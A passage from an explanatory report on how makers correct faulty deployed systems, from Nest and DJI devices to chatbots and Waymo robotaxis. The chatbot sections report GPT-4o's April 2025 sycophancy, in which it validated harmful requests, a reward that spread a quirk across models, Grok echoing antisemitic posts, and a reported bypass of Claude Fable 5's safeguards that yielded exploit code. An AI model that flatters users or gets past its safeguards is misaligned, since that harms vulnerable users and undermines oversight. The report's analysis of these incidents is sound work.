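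Both companies also tried to improve the devices that their assistants control. In April 2026 Google gave device makers a web page for monitoring connection errors. Amazon's *What's New in Alexa-Enabled Smart Home* lists new reliability standards for certified devices in August 2025 and, in May 2026, a preview of a service that tests device control with ordinary spoken phrases. Device makers that run such tests before each release could catch some regressions that now reach homes. The tests would need to include phrases that households already use, because new phrases can't show what has stopped working.

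### Nest Protect: removing the feature

In 2014, a fault in Nest's smoke alarms meant that waving an arm could silence an alarm that ought to sound. Nest disabled the wave feature with an automatic update instead of waiting until it had a better gesture detector. Health Canada's *Nest Labs Recalls to Repair Nest Protect Smoke + Carbon Monoxide Alarm* (2014) dates the update to 2 April 2014, seven weeks before the recall in the United States. Tony Fadell, then Nest's chief executive, promised in a letter quoted by ACHR News that connected alarms would lose the feature within 24 hours and continue to detect smoke. Nest also stopped selling the alarm so that nobody would buy one that needed an immediate update.

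This change was much easier to test than a new model. Nest had to confirm that waving no longer silenced the alarm and that the alarm still sounded, but it did not have to distinguish a deliberate wave from somebody running out of a burning kitchen. Green Building Advisor reported that the alarm later went back on sale without the feature, at $99 instead of $129. Nest could restore the feature remotely if its engineers found a good solution.

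Unconnected alarms were the weak point because their owners had to hear about the recall to get a refund, whereas an update can reach a connected alarm without anyone knowing who owns it. Health Canada told people who couldn't or didn't want to connect their alarms to ask for a full refund. CPSC asked even the owners of connected alarms to check in the app that the waving button was off and greyed out. The two regulators also give different figures for the number of alarms in the United States. CPSC's recall lists about 440,000 units, while Health Canada gives about 200,000 sold there and another 31,000 in Canada.

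### DJI Romo: repairing the server

The DJI Romo is a robot vacuum cleaner with a camera and a microphone. In early 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, wanted to steer his own Romo with a video game controller. He used an AI programming assistant to work out how the vacuum communicated with DJI's servers, then connected with the digital token that identified him as its owner. Nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries responded, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. He could watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and draw floor plans of the homes.

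The mistake was in a server that passed messages between the vacuums and DJI. DroneXL (2026) explains that the server checked whether somebody was a genuine user but not which devices that user was allowed to access. DJI's encryption of the connections didn't help because the server itself sent the information to the wrong person.

DJI could fix the fault on its servers without any action from owners. It released one patch on 8 February and another on 10 February. Because the first had not reached every server, vacuums were still exposed when a DJI spokesperson told the technology site The Verge that the company had fixed the flaw. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army* (2026), Azdoufal showed about thirty minutes later that thousands of vacuums were still responding, including the Verge journalist's review unit. A simple check of every server from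 an ordinary user's account would have revealed the gap.

DJI says in *Security and Continuous Improvement* that it found the problem itself in late January, has fully resolved it and has no evidence that anybody misused customers' data. Those claims cover only the server flaw. Azdoufal told The Verge about other weaknesses, including a way to view his own vacuum's camera without its PIN, and at least one was still unfixed on 17 February.

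The cameras therefore stayed exposed for more than a week after DJI knew about the flaw. The company might have been able to suspend remote video while it worked on a fix, as Nest had done with its wave feature, and the vacuums could still have cleaned floors. DJI's public statements mention no such step. Suspending a feature seems well worth the inconvenience when a flaw threatens privacy, because no later patch can undo what a stranger has already seen.

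Other well-known failures of robot vacuums were security flaws too. Malwarebytes reports that hackers took over Ecovacs robots in several American cities in 2024 and used them to shout insults and chase pets. In September 2025 South Korea's consumer watchdog tested six brands and found serious flaws in three Chinese models. These cases are a poor guide to how often an update makes a home robot worse, and they provide no evidence about AI toys. To measure how often updates make devices worse, researchers would need failure rates from before and after each release.

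### What makes homes difficult

A thermostat maker has to support whatever equipment builders and previous owners installed, whereas a company that updates its own servers knows what they contain. Google's log of Nest thermostat updates includes separate fixes for heat pumps, heat-only systems, and a type of combination boiler. A release in April 2015 fixed a bug connected with British Summer Time, less than two weeks after the clocks changed. Another, in February 2012, fixed a battery fault that had appeared in a few thermostats after a service outage. A laboratory can reproduce any of these conditions, but not every combination of them.

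Households also connect devices from different companies, which makes faults harder to trace. In December 2015 Stacey Higginbotham's thermostat began raising the heat at night from 68 °F to 76 °F (20 °C to 24 °C), a separate problem from the battery bug. In *Nest, the Poster Child for the Smart Home, Is Having Relationship Issues*, Higginbotham (2016) writes that Nest first blamed her garage-door opener, which could not set the temperature. Disconnecting it didn't help, so Nest blamed her fitness tracker, and the problem stopped after she disconnected that. Nest had also told a customer of another company, Numerous, that the Numerous app was turning up her heating, although the app could only read the temperature. Nest later acknowledged that a server problem made it hard to pinpoint faults involving partners' products.

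Testing an update on the thermostat alone is therefore not enough. By October 2015, about one in eight homes with a Nest product had linked it to another company's device or service. A canary group should include such homes, and the maker should record what they have connected. Otherwise it may blame the wrong product, as Nest did.

An office might have an administrator who notices a failed update and knows how to reverse it, but homes rarely have anyone trained to run the equipment. Whoever is home has to fix it, perhaps at night with a baby in a cold room. Nest's repair procedure required this person to remove a device from the wall and have the right cable. An elderly or ill resident might be unable to do this and also be in the most danger from the cold. If the house is empty, nobody is there to notice that the heating has failed, and the pipes may freeze before the owner returns.

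### Keeping the basic function

A Nest thermostat with a flat battery could not turn on the heating, whereas a smoke alarm without its waving feature still did its main job. Kent Goldman, a San Francisco resident, had a similar thermostat failure in November 2015. He waited on hold for over an hour and, while still on the phone, bought a mechanical thermostat at a hardware shop for about $25.

Even a rule that turns on the heating below 5 °C would not have helped these households if it ran on the same battery. A fallback has to be independent of the part that fails. For heating, this could be a small mechanical thermostat wired directly to the boiler, which would turn the boiler on near freezing whatever the main thermostat was doing. This would protect the pipes, but the family would still be cold.

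The right fallback depends on the device. Higginbotham's overheated house suggests that heating needs a maximum temperature as well as a minimum. A light should still respond to its wall switch when the voice assistant misunderstands, and a robot vacuum can usually just stop. A door lock is harder, because failing open lets in burglars and failing shut could trap people in a fire. A handle that always opens the door from inside, with an ordinary key for the outside, avoids both problems without software.

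A fallback also gives the maker more time to test a patch. If every house with a failed thermostat will stay above freezing, the maker can try the patch in a small group of homes before sending it to the rest. Without a fallback, each extra day of testing may mean more burst pipes. But a mechanical backup thermostat may sit unused for ten years, so someone should check occasionally that it still turns on the boiler.

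## How have chatbot makers corrected a faulty live model?

A chatbot's maker can usually replace a faulty model for everyone within a day or so, without users having to take a device off the wall and charge it from a cable. The fault tends to take longer to notice than to fix because a faulty chatbot, unlike a thermostat that has switched off, still seems to work. It keeps answering fluently, and some people may prefer the faulty answers.

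### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI rolled out a new version of GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they wrote. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected examples. One user described sacrificing three cows and two cats to save a toaster from a runaway trolley, and ChatGPT answered that this was not wrong. Another, pretending to have an eating disorder, asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger pangs and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI acknowledged a week later that the model had also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

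The problem came from the reward signals, the scores used in training to rate a model's answers. OpenAI combines several, including scores for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

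Invented numbers show how two harmless changes can add up to a harmful one. Suppose an honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. Training favours whichever has the higher weighted total:

| Weight on main signal | Weight on user approval | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
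| 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

If two changes each move a tenth of the weight to user approval, engineers who test them separately will see the honest answer score higher both times, even though the flattering answer scores higher when the changes are combined.

The tests before launch did not clearly reveal the problem. The model generally did well on stored question sets, including those on behaviour, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. None of OpenAI's required pre-release tests measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although its researchers were studying related problems. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good scores and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

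According to a New York Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, users returned more often to a version of ChatGPT labelled HH than to the other candidates. The team responsible for the chatbot's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it, but management approved it to favour engagement. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* notes that the newspaper interviewed more than 40 current and former employees.

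This conflicts with OpenAI's report, which said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers worried more about tone and style. Both accounts could be partly true if testers used different words for the same complaint. If the newspaper is right, though, OpenAI had found the fault and released the update anyway, so more testing would have helped only if somebody could also stop the launch.

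By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI knew the model was not working as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt, which removed much of the problem, and on Monday it started restoring the previous model. The rollback took about a day because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults.

Accounts differ on which version OpenAI restored. The Batch names one from November 2024, while The Decoder names one from March 2025. If it was the March version, the rollback may have removed only the worst of the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that in March, before the faulty update, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and other leaders had already received a stream of puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else did.

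### Which check could have caught it?

A direct test for sycophancy would probably have worked, and it would have taken little effort. Researchers at Anthropic had published studies of the problem in 2022 and 2023. One simple method is to ask each factual question twice, with the user claiming a different answer each time, and count how often the model agrees with both claims. Suppose the old model does this on 10% of questions and the new one on 20%. With 500 questions for each model, the difference would typically vary by about two percentage points by chance, so a ten-point rise would be hard to mistake for noise.

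A larger trial with users would not have helped, because its measures favored the faulty model. OpenAI compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. The update had been trained partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so a good result partly confirmed that the training had worked. If people enjoy flattery, adding users would only have made the faulty model's lead more certain. The trial needed a separate measure, such as having reviewers read a random sample of conversations and mark where the model had agreed with something false.

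OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a release, but they mostly tested whether the model would help a malicious user, and in this case the user was the person at risk. OpenAI also tested high-stakes subjects such as suicide and health, but those tests did not stop the update either.

The expert testers did notice that something felt off. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting the automated tests and user trials over them. It might be better for a tester's unease to trigger a targeted test than to block a launch, since people often dislike a change of tone at first and blocking would delay many good updates. If OpenAI had asked the testers what felt off and then used 500 questions to test the model for it, the launch might have slipped by a day or two.

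A slower rollout would have limited the damage. OpenAI released the update to all users within two days, then took two more to recognise the fault. If it had paused at 5% of its 500 million weekly users over the weekend, about 25 million people would have had the flattering model, probably enough for complaints to show a pattern by Sunday.

### Did OpenAI keep its promises?

OpenAI promised to treat problems with personality, deception or reliability as reasons to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions and the user trials looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and in some cases let volunteers try a model early. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, but it promised to announce even small updates in future and list their known limitations.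 In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to let users choose between several default personalities.

Outsiders can check some of these promises. The system card for GPT-5, the safety document OpenAI published with the model in August 2025, included measurements of sycophancy, and ChatGPT gained a choice of personalities. The most important promise in April was that a tester's objection could stop a release, but it is much harder to tell from outside whether one ever has.

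The choice of personalities later caused another fault. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* explains why the company's models, starting with GPT-5.1, began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. While training a personality called Nerdy, OpenAI had unknowingly given especially high rewards to such metaphors, and the habit spread. No test score dropped, and a single goblin in an answer looks like a joke, so the fault became visible only when people compared many answers across several generations of models.

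Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* reported that OpenAI and some users noticed a bigger rise in goblin mentions after the release of GPT-5.4, and that the investigation that followed found the first link to the cause. The next model, GPT-5.5, still had the habit in early testing, so OpenAI again used instructions as a stopgap. Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’* reported that the system prompt for OpenAI's programming tool twice included an instruction not to mention goblins, pigeons or various other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

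Mentions of goblins do little harm, but the way they spread is worrying. A reward meant for one optional personality changed how the models talked more widely, and the change lasted through several releases although the company had promised to watch for changes in behaviour. If a reward made a model slightly too reassuring about medical symptoms, that habit could spread in the same way, and readers would find it much harder to notice than an out-of-place word.

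### Anthropic's three bugs of 2025

In August and September 2025, three bugs in the systems surrounding Anthropic's Claude made its answers worse, though the model itself was sound. The company's tests missed the bugs partly because results varied so much between runs that a small decline did not stand out.

The first was the bug that sent between 0.8% and 16% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. But Anthropic found that about 30% of Claude Code users active in that period had at least one message misrouted. Even at the original rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 independent requests would have had a 30% chance of encountering the bug.

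In practice the requests were not independent, because a server that had answered a person tended to receive that person's next messages too. Some people therefore got a long run of poor answers while others had no trouble, and their reports seemed to contradict each other. The fault was also far rarer for customers who reached Claude through other companies' cloud services. On Amazon's, it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

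The second bug was easier to recognise. From 25 August, a wrong setting made some servers give a high probability to words that should almost never appear, so a person who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters to its release process. A simple program can run this test on every answer.

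The third bug came from a repair. To write each word, Claude calculates a probability for every possible next word and picks at random among the most likely. In December 2024 engineers discovered that the most likely word was sometimes missing from the list, and they added a workaround. They later traced the problem to the calculation, which runs across many chips. Some steps used more precise numbers than others, so the most likely word could differ from one step to another.

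In late August 2025 Anthropic corrected the mismatch and removed the workaround, thinking it was no longer needed. But the workaround had also been hiding a second fault, in a shortcut for quickly finding the most likely words. The shortcut sometimes returned completely wrong results, though only with certain models and when the servers processed certain numbers of requests together. The same question could get a good answer one minute and a bad one the next, and the fault could disappear when engineers switched on their debugging tools. Anthropic undid the change and later replaced the shortcut with an exact calculation, which had become fast enough to use.

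The robot vacuum's maker could run into the same problem if it removed its temporary rule about thin, dark objects once a better model was ready. By then, the rule might also be preventing other failures that nobody had connected with it. Before removing a workaround, engineers should run all their tests with and without it, including those unrelated to the original fault, and compare the system's behaviour.

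Anthropic also announced one repair too early. By 9 September, its public notices listed the third bug as resolved for Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 4, according to a copy kept by Willison (2025). Three days later, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) added that the bug had also affected Opus 3. DJI made a similar mistake with its vacuum cleaners when it declared a flaw fixed before the patch had reached every server.

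### Grok, July 2025

xAI's chatbot Grok answers people publicly on the social network X, where anyone can read the replies. On 8 July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. xAI traced this to a change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time the night before, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. An update to the code that feeds Grok had brought back a set of old instructions, which altered how the bot interpreted other people's posts. As a result it echoed posts with extremist views.

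The change was live for 16 hours, until about 3 p.m. the next day. Storyboard18's *Elon Musk’s xAI apologizes after Grok chatbot posts antisemitic, extremist content* reported that xAI then stopped Grok's public replies, although people could still talk to it privately. The restriction targeted the part of the product that did the most damage, since a public reply can reach millions of people who never asked for it. xAI later removed the old instructions, rebuilt the surrounding system and published Grok's new system prompt.

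xAI first gave a different explanation. On 9 July its owner, Elon Musk, wrote that Grok had been too compliant with users' requests, which let people manipulate it. Engineers acting on that explanation alone might have trained the model to resist manipulation and left the old instructions in place.

Based on xAI's account of the fault, a simple check could have caught it. A program can assemble the full text the model is about to receive and compare it, character by character, with the approved text. This would reveal any unintended instruction before the model wrote anything. The check would not have caught GPT-4o's fault, which was in the weights.

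Stopping the replies could not erase what Grok had already written. A week later, xAI described a fault in its newer model, Grok 4 (statement quoted in Willison, 2025). When someone asked for its surname, the model searched the internet, found a viral joke about the earlier incident, in which Grok had called itself "MechaHitler", and gave that as its answer. xAI adjusted the instructions again. Any chatbot that searches the web can find and repeat its old mistakes, even after its maker has corrected the cause.

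### Claude Code, spring 2026

Three changes made Claude Code worse between 4 March and 20 April 2026: a lower default level of reasoning, a bug in idle sessions and an instruction to keep answers short. None of them altered the model's weights.

The idle-session bug came from a change meant to save time and money. When someone returned to an old session, the product was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once. Instead, it cleared the reasoning at every later step, so Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and make odd choices. Anthropic believes the bug also used up people's allowances faster, because the system had to reprocess text it would normally have stored.

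The instruction about length limited Claude to 25 words between actions and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Anthropic found the harm by removing lines from the system prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests after each removal. It now plans to do this for every change to the system prompt, and to test each model separately.

As in 2025, the faults overlapped. Each affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a vague general decline, and Anthropic could not at first reproduce the problems. After the 2025 bugs, the company had promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems. That may be why it could immediately confirm in 2026 that the servers running the models were unaffected. The faults were in the product built on top of those servers, where Anthropic's tests were weaker.

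Anthropic later ran its automatic code reviewer on the faulty code for idle sessions. The reviewer found the bug when it used Claude Opus 4.7 and had access to all the related code, while the older Opus 4.6 did not find it. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because it concerns one already known bug and Anthropic did not report how many false alarms the reviewer raises on sound code.

Some users lost trust in Anthropic because of the delay. Fortune (2026) reported that several heavy users had cancelled their subscriptions and that an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD had called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some users felt that the company had spent weeks denying a problem they could see. Anthropic credited users' reports with helping it find the faults in both 2025 and 2026, so it needs people to keep sending them, which they are less likely to do if they think nobody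 believes them.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later because of US export controls, not because it had found a fault. Researchers at Amazon had reported a way around the model's safeguards that got it to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. After learning of this, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using the model, effective immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it switched the model off for everybody, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Users got it back on 1 July.

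Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the problem was. The company found that several weaker models could identify the same software weaknesses, and that every model it tested could reproduce the exploit. TechRadar's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 is back after US shutdown it called 'a misunderstanding'* reports that Anthropic said it had been shown no evidence of a broad way around the safeguards. The model comparisons come from Anthropic, which has the most to gain from them, but government researchers also tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, considered both extremely strong.

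To correct the fault, Anthropic trained a new filter in about two weeks while the model was off. The filter blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases and sends blocked requests to a weaker model. It also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic had made a similar choice about biology at launch, when it blocked almost every question on the subject so that it could release the model for other uses sooner.

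Narrowing these filters took longer than putting them in place. For the biology filter, the company spent several weeks rewriting the rules that separate harmless questions from dangerous ones. It then asked experts for comments, produced new training examples, retrained the filter and confirmed that it still caught dangerous requests. The improved version came out in August, two months after launch. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reported 60% fewer false alarms on cybersecurity. Part of that drop came from a policy change that lets the newer model look for software weaknesses, so the figure doesn't measure how much better the filter has become at telling harmless requests from harmful ones.

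The episode also showed that the industry had no agreed way to decide which bypasses need an urgent fix. Anthropic has proposed scoring each one on how much it adds to what an attacker could already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how little skill it takes, and how easily people can find it. The company says it would start deploying preliminary protections against bypasses in the most severe class as soon as it had confirmed their severity. Amazon, Microsoft and Google are helping to draft the scheme.

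### When withdrawing a model does harm

Everyone who used Fable 5 for work unrelated to security lost it overnight, with no chance to finish a project or test a replacement. Losing a model can also hurt people who use it for company. On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the old model, and others had come to think of it as a friend. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers within days, and Altman said that suddenly removing models people depended on had been a mistake.

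Julian De Freitas and colleagues studied a similar reaction in *Lessons from an App Update at Replika AI* (2024). In February 2023, the maker of Replika, a companion chatbot, removed its ability to engage in erotic role play. Many users felt that their companion had become somebody else, and those who did tended to mourn the old version and value the new one less. Online reactions show that some people experienced the update as a loss, but they can't show how common the grief was, because people who post about such a change are probably more upset than those who don't.

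A sycophantic model poses a particular difficulty for its maker, because the people most attached to it may be the ones it harms most. If OpenAI had kept the April 2025 version available to anyone who liked it, users such as people with eating disorders would still have had access to it. OpenAI was right to withdraw that version quickly. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 was less urgent, and the company could have announced a date for the change and let people use both models for a few months.

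Even an urgent correction can feel less abrupt if the maker explains it. Someone who opens a chatbot and finds it colder than yesterday may think they did something wrong. With almost no effort, the company could add a short notice to the conversation saying that it has changed the model and why.

### How long the corrections took

The table counts time from the day each change reached users, or from launch for Fable 5. Blank cells mark unknown values. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the fault in GPT-4o and about two to repair it. Users complained about Anthropic's routing bug for weeks before the company opened an investigation, and the fix of 4 September took up to two more weeks to reach every platform.

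| Incident | Cause | Time to detection | Time to correction | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, April 2025 | New mix of reward signals | 3 days | 5 days | New instructions, then the old weights |
| Claude, August 2025: routing | Requests sent to the wrong servers | About 3 weeks | 30 days, or up to 44 on some platforms | Corrected routing |
| Claude, August 2025: stray characters | Wrong server setting | | 8 days | Rollback |
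| Claude, August 2025: word choice | Removal of a workaround that hid another fault | | About 10 days for Haiku 3.5 and 18 for Opus 3 | Rollback, then an exact calculation |
| Grok, July 2025 | Old instructions brought back by a code update | | 16 hours until public replies stopped | Operating restriction, then removal of the instructions |
| Claude Code, March 2026: reasoning | Lower default setting | | 34 days | Old default restored |
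| Claude Code, March 2026: idle sessions | Bug in program code | | 15 days | Corrected code |
| Claude Code, April 2026: short answers | New instruction | | 4 days | Instruction removed |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5: goblins | Reward signal for one personality | Several model releases | | New instruction in the programming tool |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Reported way around the safeguards | 3 days or less | 22 days | Suspension, then a new filter |

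## Did rapid software fixes to self-driving cars work?

Waymo owns all of its driverless taxis, so it can change the software in every one within days, much as OpenAI can replace a model on its own servers. Its fixes are easier to follow than most because American law requires companies to report safety recalls to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which publishes the filings. These often give the dates of the first incident, the decision to act and the last car updated. In the two cases with the longest records, involving school buses and freeway construction zones, Waymo updated its fleet within weeks, but similar incidents happened afterwards.

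### School buses: a fault that arrived in an update

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, so that children can cross the road. In autumn 2025 some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on while it was still loading. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports of one case (NHTSA, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025).

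According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), an earlier update had introduced the fault. The cars already had features to keep them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles, and these had not caused this behaviour before. Then a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, when a car was waiting for a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the path.

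Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September. The first known incident came on 22 September, when the software was a month old. A car slowed to 5 miles per hour (8 km/h) for a school bus and then kept going. Robotaxis meet loading school buses only at certain hours on school days, and the fault affected only some of those encounters, so a small first group of cars could easily have run for weeks without showing it.

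In October, engineers investigating a rise in such incidents found the cause and wrote a fix. On 30 October Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to release it as a hotfix, an update outside the normal schedule. Waymo validated the fix, then installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The last car was updated 18 days after the decision and 56 days after the first known incident. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after finishing the update. It knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

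The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations, including one in which a Waymo car drove past a bus while a student was still in the road. According to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*, at least five came after Waymo had told the district that it had issued a fix. Shepardson (2025) reports in *Waymo to Issue Recall Over Self-Driving Vehicles Driving Past Stopped School Buses* that Waymo maintained the updates had meaningfully improved the cars' performance. Both could be true, because the rollout took 12 days and some of the cars in those later violations may not have received the update yet.

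### A wrong answer from a remote helper

That explanation can't account for an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026, eight weeks after Waymo had updated the last car. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

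An empty Waymo car approached a loading school bus from the opposite direction and stopped. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises the cars from a distance, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out.

The car had stopped correctly, and on the evidence so far it moved because a human assistant gave it wrong information. Fixing the driving software alone would not prevent that. Waymo would also have to test what the assistant can see, how the question is worded, and what the car does when the answer conflicts with its cameras. It could, for example, require an answer from a second person before the car passes anything that looks like a school bus.

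Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus that morning were ordinary passenger cars. Waymo's safety board considered how often human drivers pass school buses when it decided on the recall. Human drivers are clearly a low standard for comparison, though their mistakes don't all come from one shared fault.

### Did most violations come after the fix?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query on 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a recall's remedy had worked. The agency did so because most of the incidents it had identified came after the remedy date, 17 November 2025, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*.

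Most of the incidents could have come after the repair even if it worked, because the second period was much longer. About nine weeks passed from the wide release in mid-September to the end of the repair, and about 50 weeks from then to the query. Suppose NHTSA had counted 40 incidents, 18 before the repair and 22 after it. The rate would have fallen from two a week to fewer than one every two weeks. If Waymo's cars also drove more miles per week in the second period, the rate per mile would have fallen even further.

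The real total is not public, as the website Bot Mutiny (2026) pointed out. To compare the periods, we would also need to know how many stopped school buses the cars met in each. The majority does show that the update did not end the violations, and NHTSA now intends to find out why.

Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Eight months without a citation is encouraging, although schools close for much of the summer. Citations also miss violations that nobody sees or acts on. For example, Waymo's own monitoring found the 22 September incident, which led to no citation.

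### Freeway construction zones: April to June 2026

In spring 2026 Waymo's cars began driving into closed parts of freeways. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix on 11 April, and five did so on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had added measures to help the cars recognize closures better.

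On 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into active construction lanes. Either the April restriction had ended or it did not cover the Bay Area. Elliot Slade, a passenger in a Waymo that entered a construction zone that month, recalled signs, lights and police in the distance and said the car sped up. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that he told his fiancée they were going to die. The car eventually left the freeway and pulled into a residential neighbourhood.

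Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It found that the fault occurred because the software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Waymo did not trace this fault to a particular release, as it had with the school bus fault. The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, with production dates going back to March 2022.

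The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones, gave those zones higher priority, and made cars slow down if they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote assistants to help a car that had entered a zone by mistake. The company began installing the update on 16 June, started returning to freeways on 25 June, and finished updating all its driverless cars on 29 June, six weeks after the Bay Area incidents.

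News reports put the return later. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates it to July, and Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), a weaker source, says it began in Phoenix on 29 July. These dates are compatible with the filing, which refers only to freeway "operations", if Waymo drove on freeways without paying passengers for the first few weeks.

Keeping the cars off the freeway protected road workers, but it also prevented Waymo from collecting the evidence it most needed, which was how the cars performed in normal freeway service. The 13 spring incidents happened on three days within a 38-day period, or about one day in 13. By the rule of three, Waymo would have needed more than five weeks of normal freeway service without an incident to be 95% confident that the rate of days with incidents had fallen at all. Before 25 June, its evidence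 must have come from simulation, recordings, closed tracks or cars with a person behind the wheel.

### Closed lanes again: October and November 2026

The incidents resumed in the autumn. Waymo reported eight between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the state's permits for driverless cars, highlighted two events, which The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* dates to 5 and 6 November. In the first, three Waymo cars entered a construction zone, which other reports place on US Highway 101 near Burlingame. In the second, another Waymo car tried to get past police cars on a San Francisco freeway during a traffic break, in which police cars weave slowly across all the lanes so that nobody can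 pass. Hogan writes in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that his first traffic break confused him, but he stayed behind the flashing lights.

On 11 November the DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in California, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to CBS News, the department said the November incidents happened despite an earlier restriction and after Waymo had taken corrective action for the May incidents. The ban will last until Waymo shows that its cars can handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations. Waymo then suspended freeway service in its other markets, though it said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

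On 19 November Waymo filed a recall that, according to Rivers, covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Waymo had no final remedy, and at the end of the month the only protection was still to keep the cars off freeways. The company said none of the closed-lane incidents had caused a collision or an injury.

The counts suggest little improvement after the June update, with 13 entries in 38 days during spring and 11 in 40 days during autumn. But Waymo expanded its service area in the Bay Area, Sacramento and San Diego in August, so its cars may have driven many more freeway miles in autumn. If they drove twice as many, the rate per mile would have fallen by more than half.

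The cars and the closures may also have differed. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation driving system, while the November recall also covers the sixth. Waymo attributes the autumn incidents to unusual circumstances in which a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving in it, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A later release could have introduced a new fault, as happened with the school buses. There is no evidence that the June update caused the autumn incidents, but it was not enough to prevent them. The first incident on Waymo's list came after three months of freeway driving.

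The clusters also make the counts harder to interpret, because identical cars that fail on the same day probably met the same trigger. The 13 spring entries are therefore closer to three pieces of evidence than to 13 about whether a patch worked.

### When two goals compete

Waymo attributed the school bus fault and some of the spring freeway incidents to similar errors in how the software ranked its goals. At school buses, the software put making way for priority vehicles ahead of staying still. On freeways, it put avoiding other hazards ahead of keeping out of a construction zone.

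A simple model with invented numbers shows how this can happen, and why changing one priority may not be enough. Suppose a car that has stopped for a school bus compares two penalties and chooses the action with the smaller one:

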